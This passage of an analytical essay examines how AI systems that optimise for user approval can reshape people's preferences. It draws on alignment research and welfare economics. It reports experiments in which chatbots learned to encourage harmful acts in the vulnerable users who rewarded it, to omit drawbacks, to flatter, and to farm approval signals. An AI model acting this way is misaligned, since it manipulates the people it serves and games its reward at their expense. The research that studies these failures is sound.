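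Carroll and colleagues note that maximizing real-time reward can even mean rejecting a policy that is best by every one of the person's reward functions. Suppose a woman rates tea 10 and coffee 9, and drinking coffee would make her rate tea 100 and coffee 99. She prefers tea both before and after the change. Over two days, tea on both days scores 20, while coffee followed by tea scores 109. A system that maximizes real-time reward would therefore serve her coffee first because it raises her later ratings, although she never prefers it.

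Under final reward, influencing Bob scores higher than inaction after a single step. If the system influences him, he becomes a believer and gives that step 100. If it does nothing, he stays in his natural condition and gives the step 10. His initial objection is not counted. Carroll and colleagues therefore expect final reward to constrain a system's influence on people even less than real-time reward does. Comparing 100 with 10 also assumes that Bob's two sets of numbers share a unit.

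Long planning horizons encourage influence, so making a system plan only a step or two ahead would protect Bob under real-time reward. But it can also increase the incentive for other kinds of influence. Clickbait, for example, gets an immediate click but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that plans one step ahead accounts only for the click, while one that plans further ahead also accounts for the loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

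### Which training methods resemble these objectives

Some recommender systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts to the scores they receive. The score is usually a measure of engagement, such as clicks. Each click reflects the preferences the user has at that moment, so Carroll and colleagues argue that these systems implicitly maximize real-time reward.

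They compare final reward to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People choose between finished responses, and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. Because people choose after reading a response, when it may have already influenced them, a model can do well by persuading or flattering them.

Carroll and colleagues present these as similarities that depend on further simplifications, and they compare chatbot training to an objective that looks only one step ahead. Caution is also warranted because the people who compare responses are often paid raters, and the model usually knows nothing about the individual rater, so it can't tailor its influence to one person as Ana's companion could. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that training now also often includes synthetic data generated from written principles,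 although human feedback remains central.

Chatbots tend towards sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear. In 48% of the moral conflicts on the ELEPHANT benchmark, eleven models sided with the user, whichever party the user was. It is less clear that training on human feedback is the cause. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), the datasets of human comparisons reward sycophancy, but earlier studies disagree about whether models are already sycophantic before they are trained on such data.

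### Experiments with users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some of them rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Mixing in safety data didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

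Another of their settings is closer to judging by later preferences. A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If he tries it, he has a good experience and rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and none of their experiments involved real users. But the result shows that a system can learn to get someone to do something because he will approve of it later.

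Meta has since run a test on real users. People can react to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot with a heart emoji, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these hearts and added its predictions to the score used to train a chatbot. They trained three versions, giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

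| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a separate model trained on the judgments of expert annotators. So users showed more approval of chatbots that did worse by the experts' standard. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, which is why the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

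Han and colleagues changed the chatbot and measured how users reacted. Their results show that a company can raise momentary approval by training for it, and that approval can rise while another measure of quality falls. The researchers didn't measure whether the chatbot changed what users wanted, so we can't use the results to estimate how often a system gains approval by altering tastes.

User ratings give some evidence of what people think afterwards. Sharma and colleagues, two of the four at Anthropic, used software to search 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude for ones that might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare, and fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up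 than average.

The analysis could follow what happened next in a few cases. In about fifty, users had sent messages that Claude drafted for them, often to partners or family, and many regretted it at once because they could see that the messages didn't sound like them. In about fifty others, users had acted on elaborate falsehoods they had come to believe, such as conspiracies against them, some by ending relationships. Most of this group still believed the falsehoods and expressed no regret. Their later judgment didn't expose the mistake because the conversation had changed the beliefs they would have needed to recognise it.

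### Preferences formed in the wrong way

Defenders of the later preferences can accept all this and count those preferences only if the person formed them legitimately. Bob's approval of conspiracy theories would then not count, because a system produced it by showing him conspiracy theories.

The best-known account of how preferences go wrong is Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. His preferences are adaptive, meaning they shift in favour of the situation he is in. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker uses the word without implying that anything has gone wrong. If welfare is only the satisfaction of preferences, the fox loses nothing by going without grapes he no longer wants, and Elster took this as an objection to that view. He distinguished the fox from someone who deliberately trains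 herself to want what she can have, because the fox's preferences change without his noticing. He also distinguished adaptation from learning, since a fox who had tasted the grapes and found them sour wouldn't want them again if they came within reach.

Elster's account fits people who have lowered their hopes because they have few options, but not Ana. The choir still meets and would be happy to have her, so she isn't consoling herself for a loss. An AI system can change what someone wants while leaving every option open. Adaptation isn't always suspect, either. A pianist who loses the use of a hand may come to love conducting, and few people would dismiss her new enthusiasm just because she would have kept playing if she could.

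A condition that covered Ana would have to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence in general. Nora Ammann calls this the problem of legitimate value change, and Carroll and colleagues cite her on how hard it is to solve. Kanwal and Tran try to solve it in detail in *Constructive Alignment*. They would let an AI system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within five limits on how the system changes that person. They call these limits meta-preferences, though the term usually means preferences about which preferences to have.

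- **Inner coherence:** the system may not create too much conflict among her immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back from the end, she may not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences may not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the factual beliefs behind her preferences may not become less accurate, on average.
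- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement judges what happened to Ana by her later preferences, so we can't use it as a safeguard to check whether those preferences should be trusted. Formally, it requires D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε, where τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is her preferences at the end, D_refl measures her dissatisfaction with τ by those preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. Ana endorses what happened because the companion changed the preferences she judges it by.

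Ana could also satisfy three of the other limits. Her beliefs about the evenings are accurate, the choir is still open to her, and she would be internally coherent if the companion had changed her values and her sense of who she is along with her taste in entertainment. The companion is therefore more likely to meet the coherence limit if it changes her thoroughly than if it changes her only partly, which would leave her feeling guilty about the choir.

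That leaves bounded influence. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between her expected preferences under the system's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ_θ(t; π, π₀) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

The rule limits this distance at each step and in total over all steps. With low enough caps, the companion would have broken the rule. But the distance doesn't reflect the direction of change, so the same caps would also restrict an AI trainer that turned tired Diana into someone who enjoys exercise. The formula also compares averages. If a system used a coin toss to decide which of two opposite extremes to push a person to, the average could stay the same and the measured influence would be zero.

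Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing a baseline that fits the setting, such as what a human tutor would do in education. They grant that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence, because intervening may then be right. But someone can apply that exception only after deciding that those preferences are bad. Kanwal and Tran also accept the general point, writing that the problem stays underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

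### Can the condition do without a view of which preferences are good?

We can set some limits on how AI systems change preferences without deciding which preferences are better. For example, we can forbid deception without taking a view on whether choirs are better than feeds. This would rule out influencing Bob if the conspiracy theories are false, and it would discount the approval of the Claude users who came to believe in imaginary plots. It would also rule out a companion that turned Ana against the choir by falsely telling her that the other singers disliked her. We could also require that users know when a system is trying to change their tastes and can stop it.

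Sharma and colleagues try to go further while remaining neutral. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. They don't want AI systems to teach "good" values chosen in advance, because they think people have to discover their values for themselves. Their definition works when influence distorts someone's value judgments but leaves her deeper values unchanged, so that the two can be compared. If the influence changes the deeper values too, we have to decide whether to compare Ana's judgments with her earlier values or her current ones, which is the original question. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, but they stress that their method would miss anyone who didn't notice the distortion or didn't mention it.

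Suppose Ana's companion was honest, she knew it was drawing her towards the feed, and she could have switched it off. Some people would now accept her later preferences. Others would say that months of affectionate conversation with a commercial product is a bad way to acquire a taste. They would need to explain why it is worse than the affection of the friends who first got her to love the choir. They might point out that the company profits from her new taste, but a piano teacher also profits when a pupil comes to love the piano. We approve of the teacher largely because we think a love of the piano is worth having, and anyone who gives that reason is judging the preference itself as well as how it was formed.

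The condition also leaves open how to judge someone's welfare when a preference fails it. If the companion lied to Ana, we have a reason to blame it and to give her approval less weight. But we don't yet know that she is worse off, since people sometimes benefit from being lied to. If we set aside her later preferences, we need another way to judge her welfare. We could use her earlier preferences, but that would bring back the problem of Derek the poet.

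## How far apart are the two answers when welfare is measured in money?

Ana lost by her earlier preferences and gained by her later ones, but neither ranking shows how large the loss or gain was. Economists often measure such amounts in money, which has the advantage that the result doesn't depend on which utility function represents a ranking. Measuring in money can show how far apart the two rankings' answers are and why, but it can't settle which ranking to use.

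### Equivalent income

A person's equivalent income is the amount of money that, at the old prices, would leave her as well off as her present income does at the new prices. We have to use the same preference ranking to judge how well off she is in both situations. Economists call the difference between equivalent income and original income the equivalent variation, and *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) uses it to measure what price increases cost consumers. If a person's preferences have changed, she has two equivalent incomes, one based on her old preferences and one based on her new ones.

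Suppose Leo has an income of 100, which never changes. He spends it on an AI-supplied good, such as generated entertainment, and on everything else. At first each costs 1 per unit. The price of the AI good then falls to 0.5, and the price of everything else rises to 1.5. Meanwhile an AI system changes his tastes, so that he goes from spending 30% of his income on the AI good to spending 70%. Assume that under each ranking he would spend the same share whatever the prices. Economists call such preferences Cobb–Douglas and represent them by

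u = x^a · y^(1−a),

where x is the quantity of the AI good, y is the quantity of everything else, and a is the share of income he spends on the AI good.

If his income is I and the two prices are p and q, Leo buys x = aI/p and y = (1−a)I/q. Substituting these into the utility function gives

u = k · I / (p^a · q^(1−a)),

where k depends only on a. At the old prices, both equal to 1, an income of E gives him a utility of k · E. To find his equivalent income, we set the two utilities equal. The k cancels, leaving

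E = I / (p^a · q^(1−a)).

| | Earlier preferences (a = 0.3) | Later preferences (a = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper AI good: 0.5^a | 0.812 | 0.616 |
| Dearer everything else: 1.5^(1−a) | 1.328 | 1.129 |
| The two multiplied | 1.079 | 0.695 |
| Equivalent income: 100 divided by that product | 92.7 | 143.8 |

The new prices are as bad for Leo as losing 7.3 of his income when judged by his earlier preferences, but as good as gaining 43.8 when judged by his later ones.

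The later figure is about 1.55 times the earlier one. This ratio is 3^0.4, where 3 is the new price of everything else relative to the AI good and 0.4 is the change in Leo's spending share. The gap therefore grows with both the change in relative prices and the change in tastes. The two answers fall on opposite sides of 100 because the new prices benefit anyone who would spend more than about 37% of their income on the AI good. If Leo's share had risen from 40% to 70%, he would have gained by both rankings.

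If prices had stayed at 1, both equivalent incomes would have been exactly 100, however much Leo's tastes had changed, because the calculation values his budget as if he spent it according to the ranking we use to judge him. He actually spends it according to his later preferences, buying 140 units of the AI good and 20 of everything else. By his earlier preferences, those purchases are only as good as an income of 66.0 at the old prices. So his loss by those earlier preferences is about 34 if we judge what he buys, and 7.3 if we judge what he could have bought.

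Ana's case is like one with constant prices, because her options never got better or worse. With both prices at 1, Leo would go from 30 units of the AI good and 70 of everything else to 70 of the AI good and 30 of everything else. His welfare would fall from 100 to 71.3 by his earlier preferences, but rise from 71.3 to 100 by his later ones.

### The cost of living when tastes change

Statisticians face the same choice when they calculate a cost-of-living index, which measures how much a person's spending would have to change to keep them equally well off at new prices. The third row of the table shows this index for Leo. His cost of living rose 7.9% according to his earlier preferences and fell 30.5% according to his later ones.

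Shell recalls in *Price Indexes* that he and the economist Franklin Fisher extended the theory of this index to changing tastes, in work that first appeared in 1968. Martin (2020) explains in *Revisiting Taste Change in Cost-of-Living Measurement* that they thought comparing someone's well-being across a change of tastes would require an arbitrary weighting of utility at different times, so they held one set of tastes fixed, preferably the later one. Their index uses today's tastes to compare yesterday's budget with what a person needs at today's prices.

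They argued that today's tastes matter more for public policy than past ones. This is persuasive if a government is deciding how much to raise pensions, because pensioners will spend the money according to their current tastes. It is less persuasive if we want to know whether a company benefited people by changing their tastes.

Martin, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, measured the difference using shop records for roughly 600,000 food and drink products between late 2005 and mid-2010. The cost of living rose by an average of 1.31% a year when judged by people's tastes a year earlier, and by 3.61% when judged by their current tastes. When he compared broad categories, such as beef and chicken, using official price data, the average differences were mostly below a tenth of a percentage point.

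In *Measuring Aggregate Price Indices with Taste Shocks*, Redding and Weinstein (2020) let the change in tastes itself affect the price index. They divide each product's price by a number, φ, that represents how much people like the product, so doubling φ has the same effect on the index as halving the price. They argue that an index that ignores changes in tastes overstates inflation, and they call this error taste-shock bias.

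Their method assumes that utility has a meaningful size that we can compare before and after tastes change. Spending shows only how much people like products relative to one another, since people would buy exactly the same things if every φ doubled. Redding and Weinstein therefore also assume that the geometric mean of the φs stays constant.

The measured change in the cost of living can depend heavily on which average of the φs is held constant. Suppose two products are both priced at 1, and a unit of utility costs 1/(φ₁ + φ₂), as in their model for moderately close substitutes. If the φs change from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0.5, their geometric mean stays at 1, and spending shifts from an even split to 80% on one product. The cost of living falls by 20%, although no price has changed. If we instead hold the ordinary average constant, the φs become 1.6 and 0.4. Spending shifts in the same way, but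 the cost of living doesn't change. So a company that persuaded people to concentrate their spending on its product could appear to have cut their cost of living by a fifth, simply because the statistician held the geometric mean constant.

Martin objects that infinitely many such assumptions fit the data equally well. He adds that holding the average constant rules out cases in which people need more and more to feel equally well off. An AI system could have that effect, and the index would not reflect it. In his shop data, Redding and Weinstein's method gave inflation 5.64 percentage points a year lower, on average, than an index based on tastes between the earlier and later ones, so the cost of living appeared to fall in most quarters.

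Baqaee and Burstein (2023), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, return to a fixed ranking and prefer the final one. In symbols, their rule for a single consumer is

change in log welfare = change in log income − ∫ Σᵢ bᵢ d log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the price of good i and bᵢ is its share of spending. The sum adds up the price changes, weighted by these shares, and the integral follows them from the old prices to the new. The shares are hypothetical. They are what the person would have spent at each set of prices if she had always had her final preferences and her final level of welfare. For Leo, they are 0.7 and 0.3 throughout, so the formula gives 143.8 again.

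Official statistics usually update the shares to match what people bought at each date. For Leo, this would give 115.5 if his tastes and prices changed steadily together, 143.8 if his tastes changed before any prices did, and 92.7 if his tastes changed after prices did. Baqaee and Burstein show that official measures of real consumption can depend on the order in which tastes and prices change, and they conclude that such measures are unreliable guides to welfare when tastes change.

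A draft by Baqaee and Burstein (2021) estimates the gap between the two answers. On the usual measure, US productivity grew by 60% between 1947 and 2014. Over that period, spending moved towards industries with slow productivity growth. If rising incomes and changing tastes fully explain that move, productivity grew by 47% when weighted by final preferences. In data on non-durable consumer goods, standard indexes understated inflation for current tastes by about 0.5% between 2018 and 2019, and by about 4% between 2004 and 2019.

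The understatement arose because products that people came to want more also tended to rise in price. In the data, later preferences therefore give the less favourable answer. Leo's later preferences give the more favourable answer because his tastes moved towards something that was getting cheaper.

Baqaee and Burstein defend using final preferences with the example of healthcare, which people spend more on as they get older and richer. But they treat ageing, illness, advertising and fads alike, as things that change what people buy at given prices and incomes. Someone who has fallen ill has a good reason to want us to use her current demand for medicine, though her circumstances may have changed more than her preferences. Someone who wants a product because of an advertisement doesn't obviously have a similar reason.

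### Advertising judged by old and new tastes

These measures leave out whoever changed the tastes. *Advertising and Welfare* (Dixit and Norman, 1976 working paper, published in a journal in 1978) includes the advertiser's profits and the cost of the advertising. It compares the market before and after a campaign twice, once using the old tastes and once using the new ones. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) explains the model for a monopolist whose advertising raises both its price and its sales.

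Suppose each unit costs the monopolist 8 to make, and buyers will pay 20 − Q for the Qth unit. The monopolist earns the most by selling 6 units at 14 each. It then spends 10 on an advertising campaign that makes buyers willing to pay 2 more for every unit, so it sells 7 units at 15 each. Its profit rises from 36 to 49 before subtracting the cost of the campaign, so it gains 3 overall.

The buyers pay 1 more for each of the six units they would have bought anyway, which costs them 6. They also pay 15 for a seventh unit, which is worth 13.5 by their old tastes and 15.5 by their new ones, so they either lose another 1.5 or gain 0.5. Their total loss is 7.5 by the old tastes and 5.5 by the new ones. The monopolist gains 3 from the campaign, so society as a whole loses 4.5 by the old tastes and 2.5 by the new ones.

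The two standards nearly agree because they differ only about the extra unit. For a small campaign, Bagwell derives the same approximation under both:

ΔW ≈ ΔΠ − Q₀ · ΔP.

Here ΔW is the change in society's welfare, ΔΠ is the change in profit after paying for the advertising, Q₀ is the original quantity, and ΔP is the price increase. The last term is the extra money buyers pay for what they were already buying. It adds to the monopolist's profit but only transfers money within society.

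A monopolist advertises until a little more would add nothing to its profit. The change in profit, ΔΠ, is then zero, so if advertising raises the price, the last bit of it makes society worse off. Dixit and Norman conclude that the market produces too much of this advertising, even when welfare is judged by the tastes it creates. They find the case for this conclusion even stronger in markets with several firms.

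In *Advertising and Welfare*, a comment on the article, Fisher and McGowan (1979) objected that people may value the advertising itself, for example because owning a heavily advertised brand can bring prestige. If so, each unit is worth 2 more to buyers, including the six they were already buying, which adds 12 to their welfare.

| Tastes used to judge the buyers | Buyers | Monopolist | Society |
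|---|---|---|---|
| Old tastes before and after | −7.5 | +3 | −4.5 |
| New tastes before and after | −5.5 | +3 | −2.5 |
| Old tastes before, new tastes after | +6.5 | +3 | +9.5 |

The last row subtracts a value based on the old tastes from one based on the new tastes, and the same kind of subtraction gave arbitrary answers for Ana. The subtraction is legitimate if buyers would always have paid 2 more for the advertised version, but in that case their preferences never changed, and the campaign gave them a product they liked more. Gary Becker, who together with Stigler had argued that tastes are stable, later developed this view of advertising with Kevin Murphy. Bagwell shows that, on this view, a monopolist may advertise too little because it can't charge buyers for all the enjoyment its advertising adds.

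*Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Alston, Chalfant and Piggott, 1997) quotes a reply by Dixit and Norman (1979), in which they agreed that the real question was whether people have preferences about advertising itself or whether advertising only shifts their preferences over goods. They suspected that some people would "plump for the former view" once they saw what followed from the latter. Dixit and Norman identified the disagreement correctly, but sales figures can't resolve it, because demand could rise in the same way in both cases. It would be more useful to know whether buyers would have paid extra for the advertised version before they saw the campaign.

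Shapiro (1980) raises another objection, which applies even if welfare is judged only by the new tastes. When there are several buyers, the original purchases may be badly distributed according to those tastes. Suppose a campaign makes Maya love a product that Tom hardly cares about. Some of the units Tom used to buy would then be worth more to Maya, so there is a gain if she buys them instead. Dixit and Norman's calculation leaves out that gain.

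### From advertising to AI persuasion

Dixit and Norman's argument applies most directly to an AI company that makes its users fonder of its product and then charges them more. Some of its extra profit comes from people who would have subscribed anyway, so the profit doesn't show that users or society benefited, even judged by the users' new tastes. If the price stays the same, Q₀ · ΔP is zero, and the argument gives no reason to think that a monopolist persuades people too much. But Bagwell reports that, in Dixit and Norman's analysis, advertising that takes customers from rivals can be excessive even if it lowers prices. The same could be true of persuasion by AI companies competing for the same users' time.

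The agreement between old and new tastes depends on the change being small, so it may not carry over to AI systems. Suppose the monopolist's campaign costs 100 and makes buyers willing to pay 20 more for every unit, instead of 2. The monopolist now sells 16 units at 24 each, and its profit rises by 120 after paying for the campaign. Society loses 90 when judged by the old tastes and gains 110 when judged by the new ones. If months of conversation with an AI companion can change someone's tastes this much, we again have to choose which tastes to judge welfare by.

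AI systems may also be better than mass advertising at working out what each person would pay. Bagwell notes that the standard models assume a monopolist can't target groups of buyers and charge them different prices. If advertising adds real enjoyment, dropping this assumption improves the outcome, because a company that can charge for the enjoyment has more reason to supply the right amount of it.

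Suppose the monopolist could always charge buyers the most they would pay for each unit. Before advertising costs, the original small campaign would then raise its profit by 26, mostly by letting it charge people more for what they were already buying. Society would lose 2 by the old tastes and gain 2 by the new ones, also before advertising costs.

Sometimes persuasion leaves people worse off by both their old and their new preferences. Steedman, in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, imagines two groups that trade with each other. One uses up some of its own goods to make the other want its product more, and so gets a better price. In his example, the persuaders end up with more of both goods. Since the total supply hasn't grown, the people they persuaded must have less of both, which is worse by either set of preferences. Steedman warns that the old and new preferences won't always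 agree in this way, and they don't in Leo's case.

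## Is it enough to accept only what both sets of preferences approve?

When persuasion leaves people worse off by both their old and their new preferences, as in Steedman's example, nobody has to decide which preferences count. Dixit and Norman relied on the same kind of agreement when they argued that markets produce too much advertising. The unanimity criterion requires this agreement in every case. It treats Ana before and after the companion's influence as two selves and applies the Pareto test to them as if they were different people. A change is an improvement if at least one self prefers it and neither considers it worse.

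This criterion gives the same result however Ana's utilities are rescaled, and it avoids the worst results of the simpler rules. A system can't win approval just by creating wants and then satisfying them, because the earlier preferences have to accept the result too. The criterion also rules out keeping Derek writing poetry, because the Derek who hates poetry would object.

### Ana's evenings under unanimity

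| Ana starts with | Earlier preferences favour | Later preferences favour | Both favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | Choir, mixed, feed | Choir, mixed, feed | Choir, mixed, feed |
| Choir | Nothing else | Mixed, feed | Nothing else |
| Mixed evenings | Choir | Feed | Nothing else |
| Feed | Choir, mixed | Nothing else | Nothing else |

If Ana is bored, the companion may move her to any of the other three evenings. If she already sings, her earlier preferences rule out every move, and if she already watches the feed, her later preferences do.

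The ranking is therefore incomplete. Four kinds of evening make six pairs, and the criterion ranks only the three pairs that include boredom. This doesn't mean the choir and the feed are equally good. If they were, any small improvement to the feed would make it the better of the two. Suppose the feed improves a little, from 4 to 5 by her earlier preferences and from 9 to 10 by her later ones. Both selves prefer the new feed to the old one, but the earlier self still prefers the choir, so the criterion can't rank the choir against the new feed either.

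Where Ana starts also affects what the companion may do. If it introduces a bored Ana to either the feed or the choir, the criterion won't afterwards support moving her to the other. A company that earns money only from the feed can therefore have the companion introduce her to the feed first.

The criterion doesn't imply that the companion harmed Ana when it moved her from the choir to the feed. Her later preferences favour that move, so it counts as neither an improvement nor a loss. To forbid the move, we have to add a rule that an AI system must leave things as they are unless it can show an improvement. Much of the disagreement about unanimity is about this added rule.

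### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

Economists have developed a similar rule for people whose choices are inconsistent. Roughly, *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) ranks one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Ana chooses the choir over the feed before her preferences change and the feed over the choir afterwards, so the rule doesn't rank them. She never chooses boredom when she can have something else, so the rule ranks boredom below everything else. As long as she always chooses by her current preferences, the rule agrees with the unanimity criterion on every pair.

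Under weak assumptions, this ranking never forms a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. A majority vote among three selves could produce one, which might leave no best option. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a person's choices. Any rule that ranks the choir against the feed therefore has to overrule what Ana chose either before the change or after it.

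Bernheim and Rangel accept that their rule leaves some options unranked, but they think it can be refined in principled ways. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim adds that useful theories of behaviour generally assume people are fairly coherent, so the rule still ranks enough options to be practical. This is reassuring about someone whose choices vary a little with the layout of a menu, but less so about Ana, because the companion determines how far her later choices contradict her earlier ones. One possible refinement is to ignore choices that rest on false beliefs. This would exclude what Bob chooses as a conspiracy theorist, if the theories are false, but it wouldn't help with Ana, who has no false beliefs about her evenings.

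### Unambiguous desirability

Carroll and colleagues apply unanimity to AI systems that act step by step. They compare each policy with the inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward from π according to the reward function R_θ, and π_noop is the inaction policy. In words, no reward function that the person could come to have may favour inaction over the policy.

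Inaction always passes this condition, so the condition alone would let a system do nothing even when every self wanted its help. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second condition and call the resulting rule ParetoUD. The system must choose an unambiguously desirable policy that is also Pareto efficient among such policies, meaning that no other such policy is better by at least one reward function and at least as good by all the rest. They took the idea from a requirement in game theory that no party to a deal should want to back out.

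ParetoUD permits action in Carroll and colleagues' example of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to pursue either career, or do nothing. While stuck, Taylor likes the two careers equally and prefers both to staying stuck. As a cook, Taylor would rank cooking first, and as a teacher, teaching. No policy is best by all three reward functions, but staying stuck is worst by all three. The rule therefore allows the system to persuade Taylor to pursue either career, but doesn't allow it to do nothing. It doesn't choose between the careers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future work might look for a fair way to share the gains among the selves, but they note that an advantage of their rule is that the reward functions don't need to be on one scale.

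In Bob's case, by contrast, the rule accepts only inaction. Suppose the system has ten steps and exposes him to conspiracy theories at k of them. The total is 100 − 110k by natural Bob's evaluation and −1,000 + 200k by influenced Bob's. A single exposure lowers natural Bob's total from 100 to −10, so every policy with any exposure fails, even though influenced Bob ranks inaction last. The result is the same if Bob starts as a believer. Inaction then lets him return to his natural condition, so the rule avoids the lock-in that came from judging by his initial preferences. But Diana's case has the same structure, and there the rule leaves her tired on her couch.

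Carroll and colleagues compare ParetoUD with seven other objectives, including initial, real-time and final reward. Each of the seven can select a policy that is worse than inaction according to at least one reward function, so one of the person's selves would rather the system didn't exist. If nothing except inaction is unambiguously desirable, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system.

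Kanwal and Tran expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction often in real settings, and they argue that the rule becomes trivial without some view about which preference changes are good. Inaction always passes, but only because the rule compares it with itself. They say it passes because it leaves preferences unchanged, which isn't quite right, since people's preferences also change without AI. Their objection doesn't depend on this explanation, and the examples give it some support.

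### What counts as doing nothing?

Carroll and colleagues also study two other objectives that rely on the inaction baseline. The natural shifts objective is the repair that protected Bob but still made Derek a poet. It weights each reward function by how likely the person would have been to have it at that step without the system:

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The constrained objective scores each step by the preferences the person has at the time, but it allows only policies under which those preferences develop just as they would have if the system had done nothing.

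| Person | Natural shifts | Constrained | ParetoUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Diana | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Derek | Push into poetry | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Charlie | Make anxious about dehydration | Leave alone | Make anxious about dehydration |

Of the three objectives, the natural shifts objective is the only one that doesn't protect Derek. Only the constrained objective protects Charlie, whom the system can get to drink more water by making him anxious. But the constrained objective also rules out changes that every self would welcome. Over more than one step, it would leave Taylor stuck in indecision, because becoming a contented cook would change Taylor's preferences.

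All three objectives depend on what counts as doing nothing, which is often unclear. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender can show news or clickbait. The user's normal preferences favour clickbait, but seeing it leaves the user disillusioned and then preferring news. The researchers treat news as the default because they expect a site that ranks posts by upvotes to show it, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. With that default, ParetoUD permits only news, because the disillusioned self would reject any clickbait. If clickbait were the default, ParetoUD would permit only clickbait, because the normal self would reject any news.

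Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content face the same choice. Carroll and colleagues list several baselines these researchers have used, including posts in reverse chronological order, random recommendations and no platform at all. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment that used the last of these before the 2018 US election. People who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. But other people went on using Facebook, so the experiment can't show what the participants would have wanted in a society without it.

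The baseline becomes harder to defend once AI systems are everywhere. Suppose a rival company's feed will show Bob conspiracy theories at all ten steps unless his own AI assistant filters them out. If the assistant does nothing, the total is −1,000 by natural Bob's evaluation and 1,000 by influenced Bob's. Filtering one step would raise the first total by 110 and lower the second by 200. Influenced Bob would therefore reject any filtering, and ParetoUD would require the assistant to let every theory through. The rule that kept the assistant from manipulating Bob in the original example would thus keep it from protecting him against the rival's manipulation.

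Or suppose two companies are each ready to give Ana a taste for the feed, so that if either doesn't, the other will. Carroll and colleagues define influence as making a person's preferences develop differently than they would have under inaction. By this definition neither company influences Ana, although together they change what she wants. We could avoid this by treating all AI systems as one and defining inaction as none of them acting. But someone would then have to estimate what Ana would want in a world without AI, and there will be less evidence for this as fewer people live without it.

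Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice, and they advise particular caution about influence where defining inaction is especially hard. That advice is sensible for a company deciding whether to launch a companion, but it doesn't help Bob's assistant, which affects what he becomes whether or not it filters the feed.

### Vetoes for manipulated and merely possible selves

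ParetoUD rules out any policy that a reachable reward function ranks below inaction, even if that reward function could arise only under policies the system will never adopt. Suppose an update gives Ana's companion the ability to make her love boredom, and it never uses this ability. If Ana loved boredom, she would reject the choir, mixed evenings and the feed. Because the companion could now make her love it, the rule no longer lets the companion get her out of boredom, as it did before the update. More generally, the more ways a system has of changing people, the less the rule permits it to do. If it could give someone any ranking, the rule would permit only policies whose results that person could never rank below those of inaction.

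A defender could give vetoes only to the selves that would exist under the policy or under inaction. The Ana who loves boredom would have no say unless the companion created her. This would also let the companion encourage Ana to sing more when she has her earlier preferences and mixed evenings, because the Ana who prefers the feed would never exist. These seem like improvements, but who holds a veto would depend on the policy. If one policy would make Taylor a cook and another a teacher, we would still need to decide whether the cook gets a say about the second policy.

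Manipulated selves are a harder problem because they may really exist. Influenced Bob has as much power under the rule as natural Bob, though defenders can reply that he can only use it to block. His enthusiasm can't justify anything natural Bob rejects, which is the main advantage of unanimity over judging by the later preferences alone. But blocking can also do harm, as when influenced Bob stops his assistant from filtering the rival's feed.

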